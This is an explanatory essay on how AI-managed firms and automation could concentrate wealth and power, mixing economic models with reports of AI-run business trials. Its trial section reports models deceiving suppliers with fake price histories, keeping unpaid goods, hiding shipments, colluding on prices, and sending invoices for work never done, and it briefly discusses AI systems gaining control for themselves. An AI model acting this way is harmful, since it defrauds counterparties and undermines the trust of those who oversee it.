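# Concentration of Power Through AI-Managed Firms

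## The risk and the economic terms it rests on

An AI-managed firm is a company in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make most of the operating and managerial decisions, whoever owns it. If such firms came to do much of the world's production, income that companies now pay to employees and managers could go to AI owners, meaning the people, companies and states that hold legal title to AI models, to the computers that run them, or to the firms they operate. Some economists and AI researchers fear that a small group would end up rich enough to escape control by everyone else. Their argument has five links:

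1. Firms hand work and management to AI.
2. Labor income falls, at least as a share of all income.
3. The income flows to AI owners.
4. The AI owners' share of wealth compounds.
5. Wealth becomes power that others cannot check.

Each link can fail without the others failing, so good evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. Firms may keep human managers and still shift income to owners by automating the work below them. AI may do most office work while total pay keeps rising, because the jobs that remain become more valuable. AI owners may grow rich from new products even if wages hold up. They may also own most of the world's wealth and still lose in court and in elections.

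Today's economy is far from the end of this chain. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. 80,000 Hours divides Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by a world output of $110 trillion and gets about 0.6%. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods Walmart buys from suppliers, while output (gross domestic product, or GDP) counts only the value each producer adds.

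### Bostrom's scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the argument in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), drawing on a type of model he associated with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined a "multipolar" world, in which many AIs compete and no single one takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to the chapter, lists his assumptions: cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, governments regulate little, and the law strongly protects property.

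Under those conditions, an employer would pay a person no more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. Because software is cheap to copy, that cost would keep dropping, perhaps to less than a person needs to live on. Capital, in which Bostrom included the AI itself, had long earned about 30% of world income and would now earn nearly all of it. Its owners would become very rich, while people who own no capital would depend on charity or redistribution by the state.

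Bostrom compared workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. He also noted that people, unlike horses, own capital and can organize politically. In the fast-growing economy he described, even a modest pension fund would become valuable. He thought a single country could pay everyone on Earth a generous living wage with no larger a share of its income than many countries now spend on foreign aid. If people were destitute in his scenario, it would be because abundant wealth was badly distributed, so a great deal would depend on who decided how to distribute it.

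The economist Tyler Cowen predicts, in remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, that smart machines will always complement human work rather than replace people. He expects doctors to become coaches, friends and persuaders, and the people who work best with the machines to grow wealthy and employ others as personal servants. *Superintelligence 17* responds that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run. Cowen's forecast therefore depends on customers still preferring a human when a machine does the task as well. Bostrom accepted that some customers might have this preference, but doubted that anyone could say how common it would be.

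### Capital, labor and full automation

Capital means everything productive other than human work. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after automation, gives the example of the chair and scissors in a barber shop. Robots, software and data centers are also capital. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of capital. If a barber shop earns $100 after buying its supplies, pays its barbers $60 and leaves the owner $40, its labor share is 60%. Trammell and Patel report that the capital share has historically ranged between 20% and 40% across the developed world. Official data in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) show that the labor share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019.

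Workers' pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Suppose the barber shop's earnings triple to $300 while the barbers' share drops to 40%. The barbers then take home $120, twice as much as before, while the owner's income rises from $40 to $180. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would also raise average American wages, although it could cut pay in some sectors and would widen inequality because capital ownership is so uneven. The argument about power depends only on the fall in labor's share, since owners' incomes can grow much faster than workers' even when workers' pay is rising.

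Whether labor's share of income falls depends on how capital and labor combine. They are gross complements if accumulating capital raises that share, and gross substitutes if it lowers it. Trammell and Patel use hammers as an example of complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and the workers who use them become more valuable. Self-service checkouts are closer to substitutes, because each extra machine serves customers without an extra cashier. For the economy as a whole, the evidence favors complements. A review that Trammell and Patel cite gathered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. However, all of those estimates predate 2018 and cover machines that still needed people.

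Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put the distinction into a formula for cognitive work. Let *H* be the amount of such work that people do and *AI* the amount that AI systems do. If each earns what it contributes to output, the income of AI divided by the income of people equals

((1 − β) / β) × (*AI* / *H*)^ω

Here β is the weight of human work in production, and ω (omega) measures how easily AI's work can replace people's. Suppose β is one half and AI's work grows from the same amount as people's to a hundred times as much. If ω is −1, the two are gross complements, the ratio of AI's income to people's falls from 1 to 1/100, and people receive 99% of the combined income. If ω is ½, they are gross substitutes, the ratio rises from 1 to 10, and people receive about 9%. As AI's work grows, people's share rises if ω is below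 zero and falls if it is above zero.

Growiec and colleagues expect ω to change sign as AI improves. They expect it to be negative while AI is a tool that people use, negative for some tasks and positive for others during a transition, and positive for all tasks once AI can perform every essential one. This last stage is full automation, in which machines can do every task needed for production, so human work is no longer a bottleneck. Elevators are already fully automated, since a hotel may still employ an operator to press the buttons, but the elevator runs without one. People can still work under full automation, and Trammell and Patel note that wages might even be very high. Full automation also doesn't have to cause technological unemployment, in which people lose jobs because machines do the work more cheaply and there aren't enough new jobs to replace them, because some people may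 be willing to work for any wage, as Growiec and colleagues observe.

### From AI income to lasting wealth

Money that a firm saves by using AI does not automatically go to the AI's owner. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a productivity gain can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours or larger profits, depending on competition, taxes, ownership and workers' bargaining power. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the growth railroads made possible went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to move, rather than to the railroads' builders.

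AI rent is income an AI owner earns above a normal competitive return because rivals cannot offer an equivalent system. The only café past an airport's security gate earns a similar rent, since it can charge travelers more than a café with competitors could. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) attributes AI rent to the trained model and its brand. Anyone can hire broadly similar chips, so competition pushes down the return on hardware, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers and charges by use can add a markup. The simulation assumes that the rent equals a quarter of the value added by the cognitive part of the economy, or roughly an eighth of all output. Wossnig based this assumption on disputed research on markups in other industries. In June 2026 the leading AI companies were still running at a loss, and their investors were hoping for this rent.

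Growiec and colleagues instead argue that once AI can do all essential tasks, the scarce input will be computers and robots, and the share of income that goes to this hardware will approach 100%. The share could get that high without any AI rent, because machines would do all the work. AI owners as a class could therefore receive nearly all income even if thousands of them competed. Conversely, a few companies could collect large rents while most income still went to workers.

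Economists measure inequality of income or wealth with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If the best-paid tenth of a town's residents earn half of its income, and pay is equal within that tenth and within the rest, the town's Gini coefficient is 0.4. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They reason that if wages fell to zero and all wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth already is.

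That would be a single jump. For the AI owners' share to compound, their wealth has to grow faster than other people's year after year, because they save more or earn higher returns. If one fortune grows at 8% a year and another at 5%, the ratio between them doubles about every 25 years. Taxes, wars and heirs who spend freely can all interrupt the process. The economist Brian Albrecht complains that the parts of the case are hard to keep track of. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he picks out two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay: that labor's share of income will go to zero, and that a global, progressive tax on capital will then be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme. A reader can accept the claim about labor and reject the one about the tax, which also depends on how returns differ between investors, how fast equipment wears out, who really pays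 a tax and whether governments can coordinate.

### Inequality, control and power

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between income inequality, wealth inequality, control of companies and political power. Income is what a person receives over a period, while wealth is what they own minus what they owe, so a young surgeon with student debts can have a high income and no wealth. Owning part of a company also doesn't necessarily bring control of it. A nurse with a pension fund owns small parts of hundreds of companies and directs none of them, whereas a founder whose shares carry extra votes can run a company while owning little of it. Dominance of one market may also have little wider effect. Trammell and Patel note that two private firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots and that this adds very little to the country's inequality.

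The confusion also appears in research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and defines inequality there as a result of concentrated power. In the five-link argument, unequal income instead leads to concentrated power. An expert who rates the category as serious may have either process in mind.

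*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines its terms more strictly. Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, it defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. It calls power concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A vast fortune does not meet this definition if its owner leaves other people's votes, livelihoods and legal rights intact. Neither does a takeover of government that rivals can undo a few years later.

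In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes how concentrated wealth might become political power, a problem he treats as separate from job loss and from inequality itself. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the fact that the economy cannot run without the population. If AI removes the leverage this gives people, a small and very wealthy group could in effect control government policy. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because voters, courts and legislatures have sources of strength other than their usefulness to employers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. 80,000 Hours, which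 ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, concedes that existing institutions might manage to spread the gains, since most people, including most of today's powerful, stand to lose from concentrated power. It also describes ways to seize power that do not depend on wealth, such as a coup by an official who commands a country's military AI.

### Human owners and AI systems

The five links describe people who gain power through AI that does what they want. AI systems might also gain control for themselves, either by seeking it or because people gradually hand over decisions until they are no longer in charge. 80,000 Hours sees no clear boundary between the two dangers and expects many scenarios to involve some of both.

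Legal ownership does not settle which of them a society faces. A shareholder has a claim on a firm's profits and some say in who manages it, but neither is worth much to someone who cannot tell what the management is doing. Some people expect that in a slow takeoff, a transition to very capable AI that takes years or decades, humanity will live off its property as a landlord lives off rent, contributing little and collecting the surplus. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, considers this possible but does not expect it by default in a competitive economy of AIs.

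Income statistics can look identical whether foreign investors or autonomous AI systems take the gains. Under Growiec and colleagues' assumptions, inequality among a country's residents is the same in both cases. The remedies, however, are very different. A state can tax, sue or imprison an owner who abuses a fortune, and these measures work because the owner is a person who minds losing money or liberty.

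## How a firm run by AI would work, and what trials show

Human firms run into limits as they grow. A company that wants a hundred more good engineers has to find them, outbid other employers and wait while they learn the job. Each manager can supervise only so many people, so a bigger company needs more layers of managers. Each layer condenses information before passing it up, so the person at the top sees only summaries. Employees also have their own aims. A salesperson on commission, for example, may promise a delivery date that the factory can't meet. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the agent who does the work wants something different from the principal who pays for it.

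If AI removed these limits, companies could hand over their management as well as their work to it, and some might grow far larger than any firm today. The case for this is mostly theoretical. The AI-managed firms that people have set up are tiny, and most have lost money.

### Copying workers and managers

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do almost anything a person can. Patel, who also co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is "25% sure" that such firms would work roughly as he describes.

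His argument starts from the fact that software is easy to copy. An engineer with twenty years' experience can work on one project at a time, and her successor has to build up that experience again. A company with an equally skilled AI engineer could run a million copies, each with all the original's knowledge, and pay only for the computing. Because it would pay for the training only once, it could afford to teach the model far more than any person could learn. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together.

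Managers could be copies too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, so about 30,000 middle managers do it for him. In Patel's scenario, copies of a single AI executive replace all of those managers. The copies review every change to the company's code, handle every negotiation and follow one strategy. He thinks the principal-agent problem among employees would disappear, because every copy would work only for the company's profit.

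The copies would also pool what they learn, as Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. A central model would learn from its copies' customer conversations and engineering decisions, either through written summaries or through changes to its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It would then send out new, specialized copies. The executive at the top would no longer depend on filtered reports. Patel suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this executive, since one strategic insight might be worth billions.

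Today even an excellent company struggles to reproduce itself in another industry, because its know-how and culture belong to particular people. An AI firm could copy itself into ten industries, see which versions did best and copy those again.

Patel bases his conclusion about size on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because organizing work internally is often cheaper than buying each piece of it on the market. If AI makes internal coordination much cheaper, firms should grow. But AI agents could also find suppliers, compare offers and draft contracts at little cost, which would make it easier for small firms to trade with one another. Patel doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable. A company's internal plans need the outside test of profits and losses, and a very large company can drift away from what its customers want.

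Patel expects knowledge and data to matter more than talent in determining who gains. General Motors could copy an engineer as good as any at Tesla and still lack Tesla's driving software and the millions of hours of driving behind it. The profits would go to the owners of whatever rivals could not copy, and skilled employees could no longer demand more pay by threatening to leave. Patel also expects those owners to know little about what their AI executive is doing.

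### Hayek's argument against central planning

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planning board could ever have enough information to direct an economy. He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued in the 1930s that a board with enough information could do so by setting prices and production targets. Hayek said that much useful knowledge is local, short-lived and hard to put into words, such as which truck will be half empty tomorrow, so society has to leave decisions to the people who have that knowledge. The same reasoning explains why a head office lets branch managers make many of their own decisions.

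Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether Hayek's argument still holds once AI can do all human cognitive work. One of their examples is a chain of cafés with a head office and local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighborhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort. If she owns her café, she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain, so she tries harder. Head office likewise invests more when it owns the cafés. The best ownership arrangement makes the chain as a whole most productive.

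Two quantities decide which one that is. λ (lambda) is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when head office directs all the cafés together. α (alpha) is the share of that effort's value that she could obtain alone, from 0 to 1. With two managers, central ownership is sure to be better in this model if

λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the model's rule for dividing income, which gives three times as much weight to what a manager can do alone as to what she can do with head office. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would make central ownership better.

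In Hayek's case, by contrast, the manager cannot pass her knowledge on to head office. The café is then worth nothing to head office without her, and local ownership always does better. AI weakens this argument by turning such knowledge into data. A system trained on sales records can learn which customers like peppermint ice cream, and head office can then own that knowledge along with the café.

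Head office must also be able to process everything it collects. If the chain has *N* similar cafés and head office can keep track of *K* of them, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.1. If head office can follow only 10 of them, coordination has to make the managers' effort about 11 times as valuable. If AI lets head office follow all 100, just over 1.1 times as valuable is enough.

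Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries, and local managers with less freedom and bargaining power. They see early signs in American retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' market share has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. However, big chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk, and none of this evidence involves AI capable of running a company.

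Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that work against centralization. AI may handle rare situations badly, the law may require a human pilot or doctor, and a rover on Mars has to act before instructions can arrive from Earth. Head office's expertise may also become portable, so that an independent café renting the same AI as a chain could get much of the chain's know-how without joining it. They still expect firms to centralize wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another.

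### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Companies will probably employ people alongside AI for some time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models such firms, in which less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and take hard ones to more knowledgeable "solvers", as a junior lawyer consults a partner. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can do routine work or give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise.

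If autonomous AI knew about as much as a routine worker, the best advisers would prefer to support cheap AI workers, leaving the remaining human workers with weaker advisers. The most capable of those workers would become advisers themselves. Firms would become smaller and less productive, and the most knowledgeable people would gain while the least knowledgeable would lose.

If the AI knows as much as a solver, the effects on firms reverse. The weakest human solvers lose their advisory jobs and return to routine work, where they can handle more problems without help. Firms become larger and more productive. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can get expert help cheaply, and the most knowledgeable gain by using AI for routine work.

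AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable workers most, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. It does compete with the experts who used to give the advice. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, so a government that restricted AI to advising would give up some output for more equality.

In both models, advanced AI leads to larger firms. Local decisions move to head office in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model but increasingly stay with workers in Ide and Talamàs's, partly because Ide and Talamàs assume that human time remains scarce and valuable. Their results are therefore a better guide to the transition than to a firm with no human workers or managers.

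### Trials with simulated and real money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an AI-managed business on a very small scale. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI systems businesses to run, put a version of the model Claude, which they called Claudius, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and took orders from staff. In the first phase it was good at finding unusual products but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

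For the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude, gave Claudius a web browser and a record of what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses largely stopped, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still had to stock the shelves and correct Claudius's bad decisions. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

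Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is its bank balance at the end. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and the record had been rising by about $822 a month. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test measures whether an agent stays reliable over a long period. It is less useful for judging whether an agent can find customers, because the simulation supplies them.

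Some models also behaved dishonestly in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gave suppliers fake price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest between three other models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. A real company that acted this way could lose its suppliers or end up in court.

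Real shops have done worse than simulated ones. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and put an AI agent named Luna in charge, with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and planned the shifts. It also held about 20 job interviews, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, owed about the same amount for AI services and had just over $60,000 left, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna had lost $62,000 after four months, so one of the two articles may mix up the money lost with the money left.

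By etailment's figures, the shop spent roughly $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month was $37,500, and the AI cost another $20,000, which leaves almost nothing for stock or three employees' wages. Andon Labs probably covers some of these costs separately. If so, the shop's real loss is larger than the fall in its budget.

Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25 and approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported further problems in the first month. Another AI manager, at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to the company's account as relayed by Willison (2026).

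Luna also needed help to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

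Andon Labs then tried a contest without human help, which Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes. On November 30, 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. They had bank accounts, payment systems and websites, but they could not contact potential customers uninvited. After 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out as follows:

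| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by spending little. Many human founders would also have no profit after three days, so the contest is weak evidence about what these models could build in a year.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and cost their operators nearly $3,200. One model, Muse, spent more than 40 hours in a row asleep. Another, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately canceled the invoices.

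### Automating work and automating management

At Andon Market, an AI called Luna manages people who do the physical work. AI companies have mostly done the reverse, with people directing work that AI carries out. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that his company's AI-run businesses have no human decision-makers, although the staff's legal employer is Andon Labs, not Luna.

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by the news site Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The two percentages are compatible because Anthropic measured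 how much of the code Claude wrote, while Google DeepMind measured how often a person was involved.

Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is less reliable than a count of code. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

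These are large changes within a few months. But OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that someone had already handed to AI, so it doesn't measure how well AI can decide which tasks are worth doing. Software companies are also an easy place to start, since engineers can test programs quickly and writing them takes no physical work. Other companies have probably handed much less work to AI.

The argument about power depends on whether AI takes over a firm's work, its management, or both. If AI does the work but the managers are human, owners still need those managers to carry out their plans. If AI manages human workers, owners still have to pay wages, and the workers can still strike. Owners can do without human workers and managers only when AI does both jobs.

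### Shared errors, divided responsibility and physical work

Copies of a good AI worker also share its mistakes. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added an AI chief executive to stop Claudius from giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved roughly eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It also spent whole nights exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the executive had many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. An AI that designed merchandise was more useful, apparently because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

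Suppose five reviewers each miss one error in ten. All five will miss the same error only once in 100,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten times if they are copies that overlook exactly the same errors. Human colleagues also miss some of the same errors, but a firm that consists of copies of one model has less protection against this. The pooling that Patel describes could also spread a false lesson through the whole company at once. A firm could use several different models as a check, but it would lose some of the easy communication he expects between identical copies.

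Copying also doesn't guarantee that AI employees will serve the owner's interests. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was too generous because its training to be helpful led it to treat customers like friends. Luna was similarly forgiving with its staff. According to etailment, Petersson said that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. An owner may therefore have to choose between a considerate manager that loses money and a profitable one that cheats suppliers.

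*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that teams of AI agents sometimes acted less safely on software and consulting tasks than a single agent would have. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else to deal with. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but two measures familiar from human organizations did: naming one agent as safety lead, and having a coordinator publish a safety specification. This suggests that AI-managed firms will still need clear roles and rules, even if they need far fewer people.

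Physical work remains a separate obstacle. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot in November 2026. All nine steered it perfectly through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. Grasping was the main difficulty. Better control software may help. In a separate test with real robot arms, it raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten. The AI processing for each attempt still cost $12.72, down from $164.34, and the median attempt took four minutes.

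## What happens to jobs and wages when AI can replace workers

Using a robot arm to stand three bottles upright costs $12.72, which is too expensive to threaten anyone's pay. If it cost one cent, no employer would pay a person more than that to do it. But cheap robots would also make some human work more valuable. A warehouse that could unload trucks for almost nothing would take more orders and need more human labor for the tasks robots still couldn't do. Whether workers gain or lose overall depends on which effect is stronger.

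### Labor's share and the wage

Economists often describe how capital and labor combine with a formula called a production function:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labor. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. ρ (rho) measures how easily capital and labor can replace each other, as ω did in the formula for cognitive work by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Capital and labor are gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, each keeps the same share of income however much capital there is.

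Suppose *a* is one third, *L* stays at 1 and *K* rises from 1 to 100. If capital and labor each earn what an extra unit of them adds to output, the results are as follows:

| | *K* = 1 | *K* = 100, elasticity 0.5 | *K* = 100, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.49 | 16 |
| Capital share | 33% | 0.5% | 83% |
| Wage | 0.67 | 1.49 | 2.67 |
| Total income of capital | 0.33 | 0.007 | 13.3 |

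With an elasticity of 2, labor's share falls from 67% to 17%, but the wage quadruples because workers get a small part of a much larger output. They earn more than they would with an elasticity of 0.5, where they receive almost all of the output. But as in the barber shop example, the owners' income grows much faster than the wage, increasing fortyfold.

In this example machines become more plentiful but never learn to do new tasks. When machines do learn new tasks, wages can fall because of the cap that Bostrom described. If new software checks a batch of invoices for $2, a bookkeeper who used to charge $40 can charge no more than $2. She will probably look for work that the software can't do. Her pay will then depend on how much of that work customers want and how many other bookkeepers are looking for it too.

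### Evidence from machines that needed people

Researchers have tried for decades to measure the elasticity for whole economies. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which Trammell and Patel cite, reviews 77 studies and estimates that the long-run elasticity for the United States is between 0.45 and 0.87. With an elasticity in that range, the hundredfold increase in capital in the example above would cut capital's share of income from 33% to between 0.2% and 20%.

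*Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. The Cobb-Douglas function assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. The average estimate was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after the paper corrected for journals' preference for certain results and for weaknesses in data and method. The two reviews disagree about the size of the elasticity, but both put it below 1.

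Historical evidence also suggests that capital can't yet easily replace labor. Trammell and Patel note that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares of income. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which makes sense if labor is the bottleneck. The richest economies have also grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries. If capital could easily replace labor, an economy could grow just by building more machines, and each invention that sped up the building would permanently raise the growth rate.

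By contrast, the economist Thomas Piketty pointed out in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the 20th century. If capital and labor were complements, scarce capital should have earned a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite a study that left out housing and corrected for wear and price changes. It found that the amount of capital and its share of income had moved in opposite directions, as expected if capital and labor are complements.

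All of this evidence comes from machines that needed people somewhere. The economist Philip Trammell made this point in a 2026 interview with his co-author Patel. Even for computers and electronics, he said, only about half of the value goes to capital once you count the whole supply chain, including the people who make the machines that make the chips. Full automation would remove those people, and capital would earn everything. Adding machines would no longer make workers scarcer at any step of production, so labor's share would lose the protection that scarcity has given it.

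Even then, capital's share of the whole economy might not rise. If fully automated goods became so plentiful that people hardly valued having more, spending on them could shrink. Something like this has happened with computing. The number of transistors in the world has grown more than a trillionfold, while computing's share of the economy has fallen. AI may have reversed this. Patel noted that the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. He thinks smarter models have made each hour of computing more useful.

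### A race between automation and investment

Economies will probably automate tasks one after another. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) model an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, so customers with plenty of cheap automated goods will pay more for the goods that people produce.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the economy has one unit of labor and four of capital, each equally productive. If machines can do half of the tasks, the wage is 2.56 and labor's share of income is 80%. If machines suddenly become able to do three quarters of the tasks, output rises by about half, but the wage drops to 1.51 and labor's share to 31%, because the same number of workers crowd into half as many tasks. If owners then invest in more machines, the wage rises as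 human work becomes scarce again. It recovers fully once there are six units of capital, but labor's share does not return to 80% until there are 36.

Workers therefore depend on investment keeping up with automation. Labor's share eventually falls to zero in Bond and Kremens's model if

θ / (1 − σ) > *A* − δ − *i*

θ (theta) is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity between tasks. *A* is what a unit of capital would produce in a year if machines did everything. δ (delta) is the yearly cost of holding capital, mostly wear, and *i* is people's impatience, the rate at which they discount the future. The right-hand side reflects how fast owners accumulate capital. Rapid investment protects labor's share, which is the opposite of what one might expect, because it makes machines abundant and leaves human work as the bottleneck.

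Bond and Kremens calculate from 2019 American data that the right-hand side is at least 4.8%. If σ is 0.5, machines would have to take over at least 2.4% of the remaining tasks each year for the left-hand side to exceed that. They estimate that the actual rate is about 0.9%. They get nearly the same figure from economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would disrupt tasks worth about 5% of GDP within ten years.

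I would not take much comfort from this margin if Acemoglu's forecast proves too low. By the same arithmetic, automating tasks worth about 13% of GDP in ten years would bring the economy to the 2.4% rate. He made the forecast before AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the true threshold may be higher than 2.4%, and a few years of fast automation would not be enough, because the rate must continue indefinitely.

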